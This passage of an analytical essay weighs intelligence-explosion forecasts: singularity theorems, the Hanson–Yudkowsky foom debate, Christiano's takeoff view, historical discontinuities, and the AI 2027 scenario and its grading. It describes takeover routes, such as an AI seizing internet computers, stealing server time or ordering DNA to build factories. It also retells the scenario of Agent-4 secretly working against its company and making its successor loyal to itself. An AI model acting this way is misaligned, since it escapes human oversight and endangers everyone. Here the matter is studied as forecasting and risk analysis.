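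The theorem also changes what estimates of r can show. When r is above 1, doubling times get shorter, and they can shrink towards zero even if the generation time stays the same, provided that each round brings a larger gain than the last. In that case, an r above 1 would still predict acceleration, but not a singularity.

Li and colleagues, who cite Ord, prove a similar result in a model with continuous growth. They assume that a new AI takes a fixed time to deploy, so research effort depends on how good AI was some months earlier. Any delay, however short, keeps AI capability finite on every date, whatever the value of r. With a delay of three months and r at 1.386, capability eventually squares itself every 6.4 months. It could go from a thousand times its starting level to a million times, and then to a trillion times, in about 13 months. This is much faster than Ord's third phase, because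 each gain makes the next one larger. The proof does not cover a loop in which some of the feedback has no delay.

### Measures that reach infinity

Sometimes a singularity results only from the choice of measure. Suppose an AI gets 90% of its tasks right and improves by one percentage point a month. It fails once in 10 tasks at the start, once in 20 after five months, once in 100 after nine months and never after ten. The number of tasks per failure follows an exact hyperbola with p = 2 and becomes infinite in month ten, even though accuracy rose linearly to 100%.

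Ord compares this with the singularity that physicists once found at the edge of a black hole, which turned out to come from their choice of coordinates. He warns that METR's time horizon behaves similarly. An infinite horizon would mean that an AI could complete the kinds of task in METR's benchmark with perfect reliability, however long they were, but it might still be poor at creative work or at learning from experience. Software efficiency, which most models of the loop use for A, has a related problem, because even unlimited computing power might not help with work whose quality no program can grade.

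The scale also affects whether growth counts as super-exponential. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating, but that rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, so playing strength on the basic measure has grown roughly exponentially. Taking logarithms cannot remove a singularity, however, because if a quantity grows without limit, so does its logarithm.

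### How uncertain the date would be

Even if all the feedback were immediate, chance would affect the date of a singularity. In the model by Li and colleagues, improvements arrive one at a time after random waits, and each multiplies AI capability by the same factor. Their average rate of arrival is proportional to A^(p−1), so they tend to come faster as AI improves. The threshold is the same as it would be without randomness, with a singularity certain if r is above 1 and impossible otherwise.

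An illustration of the model uses λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, from a September 2026 working paper by Chan and colleagues, and an initial doubling time of about 4.5 months. Without randomness, the singularity would come after 16.7 months. Adding randomness makes the date depend on the size of each improvement.

| Each improvement raises capability by | Average date | 90% of dates fall between | Chance within a year |
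|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5 and 17.9 months | almost zero |
| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4 and 21.0 months | 0.7% |
| 100% | 19.0 months | 9.7 and 31.9 months | 14% |
| 900% | 25.2 months | 6.9 and 57.0 months | 20% |

The date depends on luck when progress comes from a few large improvements, because chance differences between them don't average out as they do across many small ones. Nobody knows which row of the table is closest to AI research, or even what should count as one improvement.

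The dates should not be used as forecasts, as Li and colleagues stress. Their λ is above 1, the maximum in standard semi-endogenous growth theory. Lowering λ to 1 and keeping r the same moves the date calculated without randomness from about 17 months to 23. Their theorem also implies that any fixed deployment delay removes the singularity dated in the table.

As the singularity approaches, the relative uncertainty about the remaining time stays the same. If each improvement doubles capability, the standard deviation of the remaining time is always 37% of its average, however much of the process an observer has seen. Suppose a government needs twelve months to prepare and wants a 95% chance of being ready. It has to start while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months. The illustration begins with an expected doubling time of 4.5 months, so the government would already be too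 late.

Uncertainty about r matters even more. Li and colleagues use a range for r from about 0.73 to 2.09, which gives a 74% chance that r is above 1. When it is, the median wait is 17 months, but 15% of waits exceed five years and 7% exceed ten. The average wait is infinite, because values of r barely above 1 produce extremely long waits. This kind of uncertainty makes an average date for the singularity meaningless, though a median still makes sense.

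### How soon an observer could tell

Ord thinks no measurement over a limited period can prove a singularity is coming. If A grew by 10%, 20% and 30% in three successive months and the pattern continued, it would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and would never become infinite, even though the first three months look hyperbolic. Whether the integral or the sums in his conditions are finite depends on the whole future path, and later rounds can make up for any weakness in earlier ones.

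Telling acceleration from steady exponential growth is easier. Li and colleagues assume an idealized observer who sees each improvement as it arrives, knows the initial rate, and knows exactly how much each improvement would speed up the next if progress were accelerating. They also assume that any acceleration begins with the first improvement. The table shows when such an observer could decide between the two with at most a 5% chance of error either way.

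| Each improvement raises capability by | Improvements needed | Average time until the decision | Rise in capability by then | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 3.6-fold | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 17-fold | 5.6 months |
| 100% | 9 | 17.3 months | 512-fold | 1.7 months |
| 900% | 5 | 24.9 months | 100,000-fold | 0.3 months |

The number of improvements needed is roughly 3.2/ℓ^(2/3), where ℓ is how much each improvement raises the logarithm of the arrival rate. When ℓ is small, halving it means about 1.6 times as many improvements are needed, but they come so much more often that the answer arrives in about a fifth less time.

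A real observer would need longer. If the initial rate is unknown, the number of improvements needed probably rises by another factor of 1.6, though Li and colleagues have not proved this. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number is enough. Improvements are also hard to count. OpenAI published 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts in October 2026 and withdrew three a day later because of a sign error. Many of the others have not yet been checked, and it is unclear how many would help build better AI.

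The acceleration might also begin late. Sandberg describes a version of Moravec's model in which computers add their power to a constant human research effort. If computing speed normally doubles every two years, its growth rate is 14% above normal six years before the singularity, 55% above normal three years before, and 3.4 times the normal rate one year before. Ordinary variation in the pace of research could easily hide the 14% increase.

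### Speed without an asymptote

These results make a singularity at a finite date much harder to defend, because it needs rounds that shrink towards zero and feedback without a fixed delay. Progress could still be dangerously fast without either. If automation made AI research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring what Ord calls a decade of human-only progress. Safety research, company decisions and public understanding might not keep up.

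In the model of Li and colleagues, companies could also prevent the singularity by moving a growing share of their automated researchers to other work, such as safety. With the illustrative values, growth slows from hyperbolic to exponential if companies move 47% of these researchers once AI is ten times as capable as today, and 85% once it is a thousand times as capable. Moving a constant share would only delay the singularity. Exponential growth could still outpace the ability to oversee AI if safety research has weaker returns.

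In an interview recorded in July 2026 with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Ord said that AI improving itself would probably not cause an intelligence explosion. His theorem gives this opinion little support, since it rules out only an infinity that few people expected. The practical uncertainty is how short a round can become, which AI companies could measure directly. Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and for the later stage in which models train on problems whose answers a program can check.

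## One AI that outgrows the rest of the world

Shorter rounds would speed up AI progress, but if all the leading companies shortened theirs together, each would still have rivals close behind. The best-known specific-form forecast also predicts a single winner. Robin Hanson described a version of it in order to dispute it, in a passage quoted in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016). In that version, a single AI system and a small supporting team start with resources that are tiny on a global scale. The team finds one big innovation in AI software, applies it to its own system, and soon outgrows everyone else.

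Eliezer Yudkowsky defended this forecast against Hanson in a long exchange of blog posts in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) republished the posts as a book. Yudkowsky expected the jump in capability, which both men called "foom", to take "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the outcome a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for one actor to dominate the world.

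The forecast has four steps. The feedback models bear directly on only the second.

| Step | Support from the feedback models | Further premise |
|---|---|---|
| An AI can improve itself | They assume it | AI can do most AI research |
| Returns on that effort stay high | Possible if r is above 1, and estimates fall on both sides | For a takeoff within weeks, r far above 1 or very short rounds |
| The gains stay inside one project | None | Rivals cannot copy, buy or rediscover them in time |
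| The lead becomes a decisive strategic advantage | None | Better software quickly brings control over the physical world |

### Returns on thinking

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats the second step as a question about returns on investment. An AI uses its thinking to improve its own hardware or software, and the improvement lets it do more thinking, which it can reinvest. He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. The reaction's growth depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produced. When Fermi pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod, k reached 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes until he shut the reactor down.

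About 0.6% of those neutrons arrived late, from the decay of fission products, and without them k would have been below 1. If k had been 1.0006 for the immediate neutrons alone, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. At 0.06% growth per round, doubling takes about 1,150 rounds whether or not the reaction depends on late neutrons. But each round lasts about a tenth of a second if it does, and less than a ten-thousandth of a second if it doesn't.

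Yudkowsky says he is not arguing by analogy, but the example separates two conditions his forecast needs, returns above 1 and short rounds of improvement. An AI that had to wait for new chip factories would improve slowly, like Fermi's reactor. Yudkowsky expects the first self-improving AI to avoid this wait by rewriting its own software and buying or stealing time on other people's servers.

He describes three cases:

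- **Fizzle.** Each gain in performance takes exponentially more thinking. An AI that puts a million units of work into itself gains six units (the logarithm of a million), and reinvesting those six raises the gain to only 6.000003.
- **Combustion.** Returns are slightly above 1, as they have been for the world economy. No single AI contributes more than a tiny share of progress in computer science, and growth speeds up gradually everywhere. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson.
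- **Explosion.** Returns are far above 1 and arrive quickly, so the first AI to reach this point leaves the rest behind.

Yudkowsky's main evidence for the explosion comes from human evolution. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had taken to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better minds did not take exponentially more effort. People have also never been able to use the gains from agriculture or science to make their brains bigger or faster, and an AI could do the equivalent. He himself calls the evolutionary comparison "incredibly oversimplified", and it is also indirect. The estimates of r for AI software deserve more weight because they come from the research that would have to speed up. Most of them are close to 1.

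In Bostrom's version of the same step, an AI's rate of improvement equals the optimisation power that people and machines apply to it, divided by its recalcitrance, or how hard it is to improve. If the AI supplies this power itself, in proportion to its ability, constant recalcitrance gives exponential growth, and recalcitrance that falls as the AI improves can give hyperbolic growth. The ratio restates the equation dA/dt = kA^p, so it doesn't determine p.

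### Fizzle, foom and the space between

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, argued that a system that improves its own ability to improve will probably either run out of gains quickly or improve explosively. In his view, only an "exactly right law of diminishing returns" would produce growth at a manageable pace. One reader objected in the comments that a growth rate can take any value, so no natural line separates fast from slow.

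The software models support the reader's view. When r is close to 1, each doubling takes nearly as long as the one before. In the earlier example with r at 1.2, even a tenfold increase in research labour leaves almost four years until the singularity, which is fast but much longer than weeks.

Yudkowsky had other reasons to expect a jump, which do not depend on r. He imagined an AI on a thousand processors that knows how to improve itself but needs fifty years to make the changes. It then takes over the poorly defended computers on the internet. Even if 10,000 times as much computing made it only ten times as fast, it would finish in five years, and every later improvement would run on far more hardware. Hominid brains took about five million years to grow fivefold, while a successful AI might spread onto 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes.

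This was a reasonable worry about an AI on a thousand processors. It applies less to today's leading models, because their developers already train and run them on some of the largest computer clusters. One of these models could steal or rent more computing power, but not 10,000 times as much.

Another reader of the 2008 post suspected that a working AI would consist of a small, already efficient program and a vast number of learned coefficients, which the AI could not easily redesign. Language models turned out much like this. Improving one has so far required long training runs and many experiments, which impose a minimum generation time that an AI rewriting its own code would not have faced.

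Yudkowsky expected the largest jump to come when an AI understood the theory of AI as well as human researchers do, well enough to rewrite the standard textbook. A commenter replied that this could leave years or decades of warning. People have had years of warning, but Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude leads suggest that the latest part of the change took only months.

### Species and countries

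Yudkowsky raises a difficulty with his own argument. If knowledge leads to more knowledge, the most advanced country should have left all the others far behind. He answers that knowledge crosses borders. When he wrote, China's economy was growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at about 3%, because China could cheaply import what others had already discovered. By contrast, the genetic changes that improved hominid brains never entered the chimpanzee gene pool, so the gap kept widening.

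The forecast of a single winner therefore requires AI projects to resemble species more than countries. Yudkowsky lists conditions under which they would. AI designs would differ so much that projects couldn't usefully exchange parts, and the few leading projects would keep most of their research secret. The first AI to pass the threshold would do so through a basic algorithmic improvement that nobody else had, and it could spread onto more and more hardware while still pursuing one coherent set of goals.

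Some of these conditions hold in 2026. A handful of companies lead, and they publish much less than AI researchers did ten years ago. But nearly all the leading language models are variants of one design, the transformer, so a technique that works in one often works in the others. Researchers also change employers, and a company can train its model on the outputs of a competitor's better one. It is unknown whether anyone will find a single improvement that carries AI past the threshold.

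Hanson argued from the history of tools, asking readers to imagine investing in UberTool, a company that plans to improve a set of tools by using them on one another. UberTool would keep its main improvements to itself until its costs were low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. By Hanson's count, at most three bursts of mutual improvement in history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy, so an investor would need a reason to believe that UberTool had found the next one.

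The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better tools for building tools. In 1968 his team showed the public the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and shared editing. Engelbart saw the uses of the computer, the century's most powerful invention, years before almost anyone else, and he had skilled people working on it. Yet the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Its tools had not made it radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson concluded that such tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

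Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak. The mouse helped engineers a little, but it did not improve their brains, which did most of the work. This is a good answer about returns, but it does not address Hanson's point about where the small insights come from, unless the AI can supply them all itself.

Hanson also listed fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor finishes ahead of the others. The gap widens if competitors start with unequal resources, if one win makes the next easier, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices, which he calls lumpy design. It narrows if firms need inputs from each other, share standards, or learn each other's secrets. One early form of life seems to have wiped out all others on Earth, but the gains from farming and industry spread much more evenly. Hanson attributes this mainly to information leaking more easily.

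Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on these factors, and Yudkowsky added a few more, including how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round. They disagreed about how lumpy AI would be. Hanson told Open Philanthropy (2016) that complex systems, probably including the human brain, mostly improve through many small changes, and that a firm's innovation rarely helps it outside its own industry. *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk* quotes a later passage in which Hanson observed that machine learning systems "seem relatively close to each other in their abilities".

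Isolation would also be expensive. UberTool sells almost nothing while it perfects its tools, but an AI company buys its chips and electricity with revenue and investment. If it stopped selling access to its best models to keep its methods secret, it would lose some of that revenue. Selling only older models would limit the loss, but competitors could study those models.

By 2023 Hanson put the chance of the full scenario at much less than 1%. He argued that very large single advances are rare, as are technologies that improve abilities of all kinds and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long. The AI would also have to acquire goals, and change them radically, without its owners noticing. He multiplied the chances of these features as if they were more independent than they seem to be. If each of the first three had a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of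 all three would be 0.1%. But an AI that is good at improving AI would tend to produce advances that are both large and broad. If the second feature always came with the first, the chance would be 1%. The third, long secrecy, doesn't follow from the other two, and it remains the strongest part of his case.

### Christiano's gradual takeoff

The gradual change Hanson expects is still fast by ordinary standards, with the economy doubling every few months. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarizes his side of the 2008 dispute, in which many people improve many technologies and each becomes a starting point for others, as in the agricultural and industrial revolutions. The summary introduces Yudkowsky's later dispute with Paul Christiano, who also expects AI to transform the economy within a short time.

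In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano argued that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly weaker one that is nearly as useful. Because many companies want to profit from AI, they will have put the weaker version to work before the stronger one arrives. He therefore predicted that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, so on his view the world economy would be visibly abnormal before the most extreme changes came.

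Yudkowsky's standard counterexample is the human brain. Chimpanzees share about 95% of human DNA and have much the same brain anatomy, but only humans developed technology. *Hard Takeoff* treats this as weak evidence that a few final changes to a mind can take its solutions from fair to astonishing. Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting apes for their ability to build a civilisation, so large gains could go unused until a small change released them. AI companies look for usefulness at every stage and are less likely to miss such gains. His reply is persuasive for abilities that companies can sell and measure, but weaker for an ability that becomes valuable only when it is nearly complete, such as doing research without human help.

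Yudkowsky also doubted that output would give any warning. He expected regulation and slow adoption to keep AI out of most of the economy until it was too late, so the four-year doubling would never come. Weak-link models lend his view some support, because AI could become very capable while the tasks it can't do still hold down total output. AI could then improve gradually, as Christiano expected, without the visible economic effects he also expected.

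Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding an earlier test. Yudkowsky's theory makes its firmest predictions about AI well above the level of John von Neumann, and he is less sure of a takeoff the further below that level an AI is, so the theory rules out little that could happen earlier. In 2021 they did disagree about how likely an AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky gave this at least a 16% chance and Christiano about 8%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-level results in July 2025.

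Taken at face value, that result only doubles the odds of Yudkowsky's view over Christiano's. It also concerns the speed of progress, not its concentration. Two companies reached the standard within days of each other, as Hanson would have expected. Yudkowsky separately acknowledged that deep learning had scaled and generalised much faster, and earlier, than in the picture he had defended in 2008. Hanson had expected emulated brains.

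### Jumps in past technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examined how often technologies leap ahead of their own trends. It covered 38 trends in about 21 areas, from ship sizes to chess programs. For each new record, it extended the previous trend and calculated how many years early the record had come. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by two a year, and now reaches 800. That is 100 years of progress in five, so the new record came 95 years early.

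They found that 63 events produced 88 jumps of at least ten years. Many of these jumps were in trends so short or noisy that a jump meant little. Ten events produced a jump of more than a century that clearly broke with the earlier trend.

| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
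| SS *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Ship size | About 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | Bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon | About 500 |
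| Ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Working temperature | 140 |

About a third of the trends contained one of these large, clear jumps. On average, a trend had roughly a one in a thousand chance of such a jump in any year, and the jumps accounted for 14% of all progress. The researchers had picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so they treat the figures as a loose upper bound.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that features of a product, such as the size of a ship, jumped much more often than measures of how well the product did its job. An AI's general ability is closer to a measure of how well it does its job. Neither of the two AI trends in the study jumped ten years ahead of trend. AlexNet, the 2012 program that began the deep learning boom in image recognition, was only a few years ahead, and the most striking point in the chess record was four years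 ahead.

But a ten-year threshold is far too coarse for AI today. If software efficiency roughly triples each year, a ten-year jump would be a 59,000-fold improvement. At that rate, a project that suddenly got two years ahead would have software nine times as efficient as everyone else's, and AI Impacts would not have counted that as a discontinuity.

Some jumps also came from smooth progress across a threshold. Aeroplanes became steadily faster from 1903, but they could not affect the record for transatlantic speed until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The record then rose fourfold at once. AI research might jump in the same way if AI helps only moderately until it can complete whole projects by itself. Grace points out that observers could have foreseen a jump of this kind by tracking speed and range separately. In 14 of the 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply,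 the change coincided with a jump, so a sudden leap in AI would be a reason to expect fast progress afterwards.

The *Great Eastern* is a reason to be cautious about the trends themselves. British warships had been growing along a roughly hyperbolic curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. The ship lost money, and by many measures nobody built a larger one for forty years.

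A technology can jump far ahead of its field's trend without giving one competitor a decisive lead. The transatlantic telegraph was two thousand years ahead of its trend but gave its owners no power over the rest of the world. Nuclear weapons come closest to what Bostrom had in mind. The United States was the only country to have them from 1945 until the Soviet test of 1949. It did not use this monopoly to take control of the world, although it might have gained far more from it than it tried to. No other event in the table gave one actor anything like that power, so the historical rate of decisive leads is much lower than the rate of jumps.

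### How long a lead lasts

Leads in AI have been much shorter than four years. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have repeatedly overtaken each other since 2023. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the best open models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen.

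Bostrom argues that even a short lead could matter if the takeoff is shorter still. If AI goes from human level to far beyond it in three weeks, a project with a three-month lead finishes before anyone else begins, which gives it an overwhelming advantage. If the same change takes three years, several projects will go through it at the same time.

The measured gaps come from years in which people still did most AI research and companies sold their best models soon after finishing them. Once research is fully automated, the leader could reserve its best system for internal use, where it would speed up further research and rivals couldn't study it. Published scores also miss any lead a company has in unreleased models. The recent record is therefore evidence against a large lead at the start of an explosion, but it doesn't show that a small lead would stay small.

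Suppose one company is three months ahead of its rival when full automation makes its progress ten times as fast. The table shows the gap in months of progress at the old pace, under three assumptions about the rival.

| When the rival speeds up tenfold | Gap at the start | After 3 months | After 12 months | Time the rival then needs to reach the leader's current level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 3 | 30 | 111 | 111 months |
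| At the same moment as the leader | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 days |
| On reaching the level at which the leader sped up | 3 | 30 | 30 | 3 months |

If only the leader speeds up, it is more than nine years ahead after a year. If everyone speeds up at once, perhaps because the companies buy the same tools, the lead shrinks to days. The assumption in the last row seems the most natural for companies that work separately with similar methods. The rival stays three months behind on the calendar, but those months now contain two and a half years of progress. Whether that lead is decisive depends on what two and a half years of AI progress would make possible.

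Leaks limit the gap in a similar way. A rival that could copy everything the leader knew six months earlier would never fall behind by more than sixty months of progress at the old pace, however long the speed-up lasted.

The table assumes a single step in speed. If progress keeps accelerating, the gap between two projects on identical curves widens. On a hyperbola with p = 2, a leader three months ahead has 1.25 times its rival's capability when the leader is a year from the model's singularity, twice as much at three months, and four times as much at one month. With exponential growth the ratio would stay constant, and with p below 1 it would shrink. The rising ratio is the feedback models' only real contribution to the case for a single winner. This effect lasts only until the rounds reach their minimum length, and if growth is exponential after that, the ratio stops rising.

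### From better software to control of the world

In Yudkowsky's illustration of how an AI could gain physical power, it predicts how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make molecules to order (some within 72 hours), and uses the products to build molecular factories. After that, it no longer needs anyone's chips or robots. AI has since become very good at predicting protein structures, but this has not led to molecular factories. The rest of the plan would have to work quickly and with few failed experiments, and readers objected as early as 2008 that an AI would have to test its ideas in the world, as scientists do.

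Slower routes give others time to respond. Suppose a project produces a thousandth of the world's output. It would overtake everyone else's combined output in about ten months if its own doubled every month, but it would need at least ten years if it doubled every year. For most of those years, it would depend on suppliers, customers and governments that could see what was happening.

A project may not need to outproduce the world, however. Charles Jones's argument about weak links implies that breaking things is easier than building them, so a project that was far ahead in cyberattacks or weapons design could try to coerce others long before it was rich. It could also use an early lead to sabotage its rivals, or to seize computing power and defend it. Yudkowsky made this last point in 2008, arguing that a computer controlled by one AI is no longer available to another. This path needs much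 less growth than the biological one, but it requires the project's owners, or the AI itself, to want such a conflict and expect to win it.

Several competing projects would not necessarily be safer for everyone else than a single winner. European colonial powers repeatedly fought each other and still conquered much of the world. If advanced AI systems found it easier to bargain with one another than with people, people could lose control even if no single system became dominant.

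## AI 2027: a dated scenario and its record so far

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is a specific-form forecast that dates almost every step. In its scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its own research and has a superintelligence by December 2027. Lead author Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, the forecaster Eli Lifland and the blogger Scott Alexander, after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

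*AI 2027* takes its title from the year its authors thought most likely, though their median dates were somewhat later. The timing matched Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland accepts that so much detail makes the scenario less likely to come true, but thinks working through one path is still useful.

### The story

OpenBrain concentrates on AI that helps with AI research. The table shows how much faster OpenBrain's algorithms improve than they would with human researchers alone.

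| Date in the scenario | System | Speed of algorithmic progress | What the system can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 times | Well-specified coding tasks |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 times | Nearly match top experts at building experiments |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 times | Outdo the best human programmers |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, improved | 10 times | Most research, with human advice |
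| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 times | Outdo any human AI researcher |

AI 2027 includes weak links that limit how much automated programming speeds up AI progress. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers at 30 times normal speed. Algorithms improve only four times as fast, because Agent-3 still has poor judgement about which experiments to run, and the experiments need chips. By June algorithms improve ten times as fast, but about half of normal AI progress comes from adding chips, which arrive no faster than before, so overall progress is only about five times as fast.

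In AI 2027, China has 12% of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026, and its best company, DeepCent, is six months behind. The government then pools the country's AI research around DeepCent, and in February 2027 its spies steal Agent-2. By autumn DeepCent is two months behind.

That gap matters when OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is working against the company. Agent-4 has acquired goals its training was not meant to produce, and it plans to make its successor loyal to itself. A whistleblower leaks the evidence in October 2027, and a joint committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The scenario then splits into two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown". In the slowdown, people stay in control. Rodriguez and Cox summarise the two outcomes as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

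The only general claim in AI 2027 is that better AI speeds up the research that makes AI better. Its prediction that coding will be automated before the rest of research is more specific. OpenBrain's lead, the theft, the dates and the endings are more specific still, and all of them could be wrong even if AI research accelerated.

### From task length to dates

The dates come from two quantitative forecasts published alongside the story. The AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* uses two methods to estimate when a leading company will have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply.

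The time-horizon extension method starts from METR's time horizons, which doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. The forecasters choose the time horizon a superhuman coder would need, count the doublings to reach it, and add time for the difference between METR's tasks and real work. Going from one hour to 2,000 hours, a working year, takes 11 doublings, or 44 months at four months per doubling.

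Benchmarks-and-gaps instead estimates when AI will reach the top score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and then how long it will take to get from there to a superhuman coder. A critic in *Comments on AI 2027* objects that this approach has a poor record, because people discover new gaps once AI has closed the ones they listed. The reply is that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from the real job. That is true of chess, but the current list of gaps may still be incomplete.

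The model's forecasts were much less precise than the scenario. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* gives Lifland's median from the benchmarks-and-gaps model as 2028, with an 80% range from 2025 to beyond 2050. He moved the median to 2030 to allow for factors outside the model, such as government intervention and geopolitical trouble. FutureSearch forecasters used the same model and got 2032 and then 2033.

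A separate takeoff forecast covers the steps after the superhuman coder. For each step, it estimates how long human researchers would need and then adjusts for the speed-up from AI. If a step would take people ten years and AI makes research 25 times as fast, the step takes less than five months. In the scenario, an AI that surpasses people at all AI research arrives five months after the superhuman coder. An AI vastly better than any human researcher follows three months later, and superintelligence one month after that.

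AI 2027 describes the software loop with milestones instead of an equation, so it depends on the same disputed returns to research. It says the changes it places in 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, so a year of the scenario could take as long as five years.

### A curve that barely depends on its starting point

*A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), published in June 2025 by a pseudonymous computational physicist, is the best-known technical criticism. It mainly criticizes the version of the model in which time horizons grow super-exponentially. This curve reaches very high values at almost the same date regardless of the starting data.

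The reason is that the doubling time keeps shrinking. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months, as in hyperbolic growth with p at about 1.15. The table shows how long AI would take to reach tasks of one working year from different starting points.

| Time horizon at the start | Every doubling takes four months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
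|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 44 months | 27 months |
| 1 minute | 67 months | 33 months |
| 1 second | 91 months | 36 months |
| 1 millisecond | 131 months | 39 months |

An AI that could do only a millisecond of human work would be useless, yet on the accelerating curve it can do year-long projects less than a year after an AI that starts at an hour. The lower rows show that the forecast date depends on the length of the first doubling and on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and hardly at all on how capable AI is today. They do not make the forecast wrong, since nobody thinks the true starting point is a millisecond. If each doubling took only 5% less time, the first row would rise from 27 months to 34.

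The evidence for a steadily shrinking doubling time was thin. A drop from seven months to four could be a single shift to a faster exponential, as in Hanson's growth modes. *The practical value of flawed models*, which reports an independent run of the simulation, set the probability of super-exponential growth to about zero.

Lifland had checked the critique for errors before it appeared, and the forecasters accepted some of it. They agreed that a graph they had publicised did not show their model's typical path when the superhuman coder arrived in March 2027. They also dropped one of their arguments for super-exponential growth and thought RE-Bench perhaps did not belong in the model. They had already updated the model that June, though titotal thought most of the objections still applied. By July their changes had pushed the median back a year and a half.

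The AI Futures Project replaced its old model at the end of 2025, within nine months of publishing the scenario. The *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model did, largely because it assumes that AI will speed up research less before that point. The new model therefore does not support the scenario's dates.

### The authors' grades

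In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) expresses each result as a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion in April 2025 to $500 billion in October. The scenario predicted that level by June, so the rise took six months instead of two, about a third of the predicted pace.

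Overall, they concluded that progress on the quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. The results varied widely:

- **Revenue** was slightly ahead, with OpenAI at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion.
- **Coding benchmarks** were well behind. The scenario had scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, and the best actual score was 74.5%.
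- **Time horizons** were at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path from the original model, but 0.66 times the pace of the graph published with the scenario, which contained an error.
- **The speed-up of AI research by AI** was behind. The estimate for the end of 2025 was about what the authors had believed was already true at the start of that year.

The overall figure depends on the method of averaging. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within categories first, which gave 58% to 66%. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives 75%, and the median is 84%. They preferred the lower figures because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which they consider less informative about AI progress. That is sensible, and choosing the less flattering figures counts in their favour, but they also wrote the predictions, chose the measures, estimated several of the outcomes and marked the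 results.

They later revised the 65% towards 75%, and in August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70–90%. Some of this increase comes from dropping the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which had gone badly, and the computing predictions for late 2025. The scores are therefore not directly comparable, and the rise from 65% does not by itself show that AI progress sped up.

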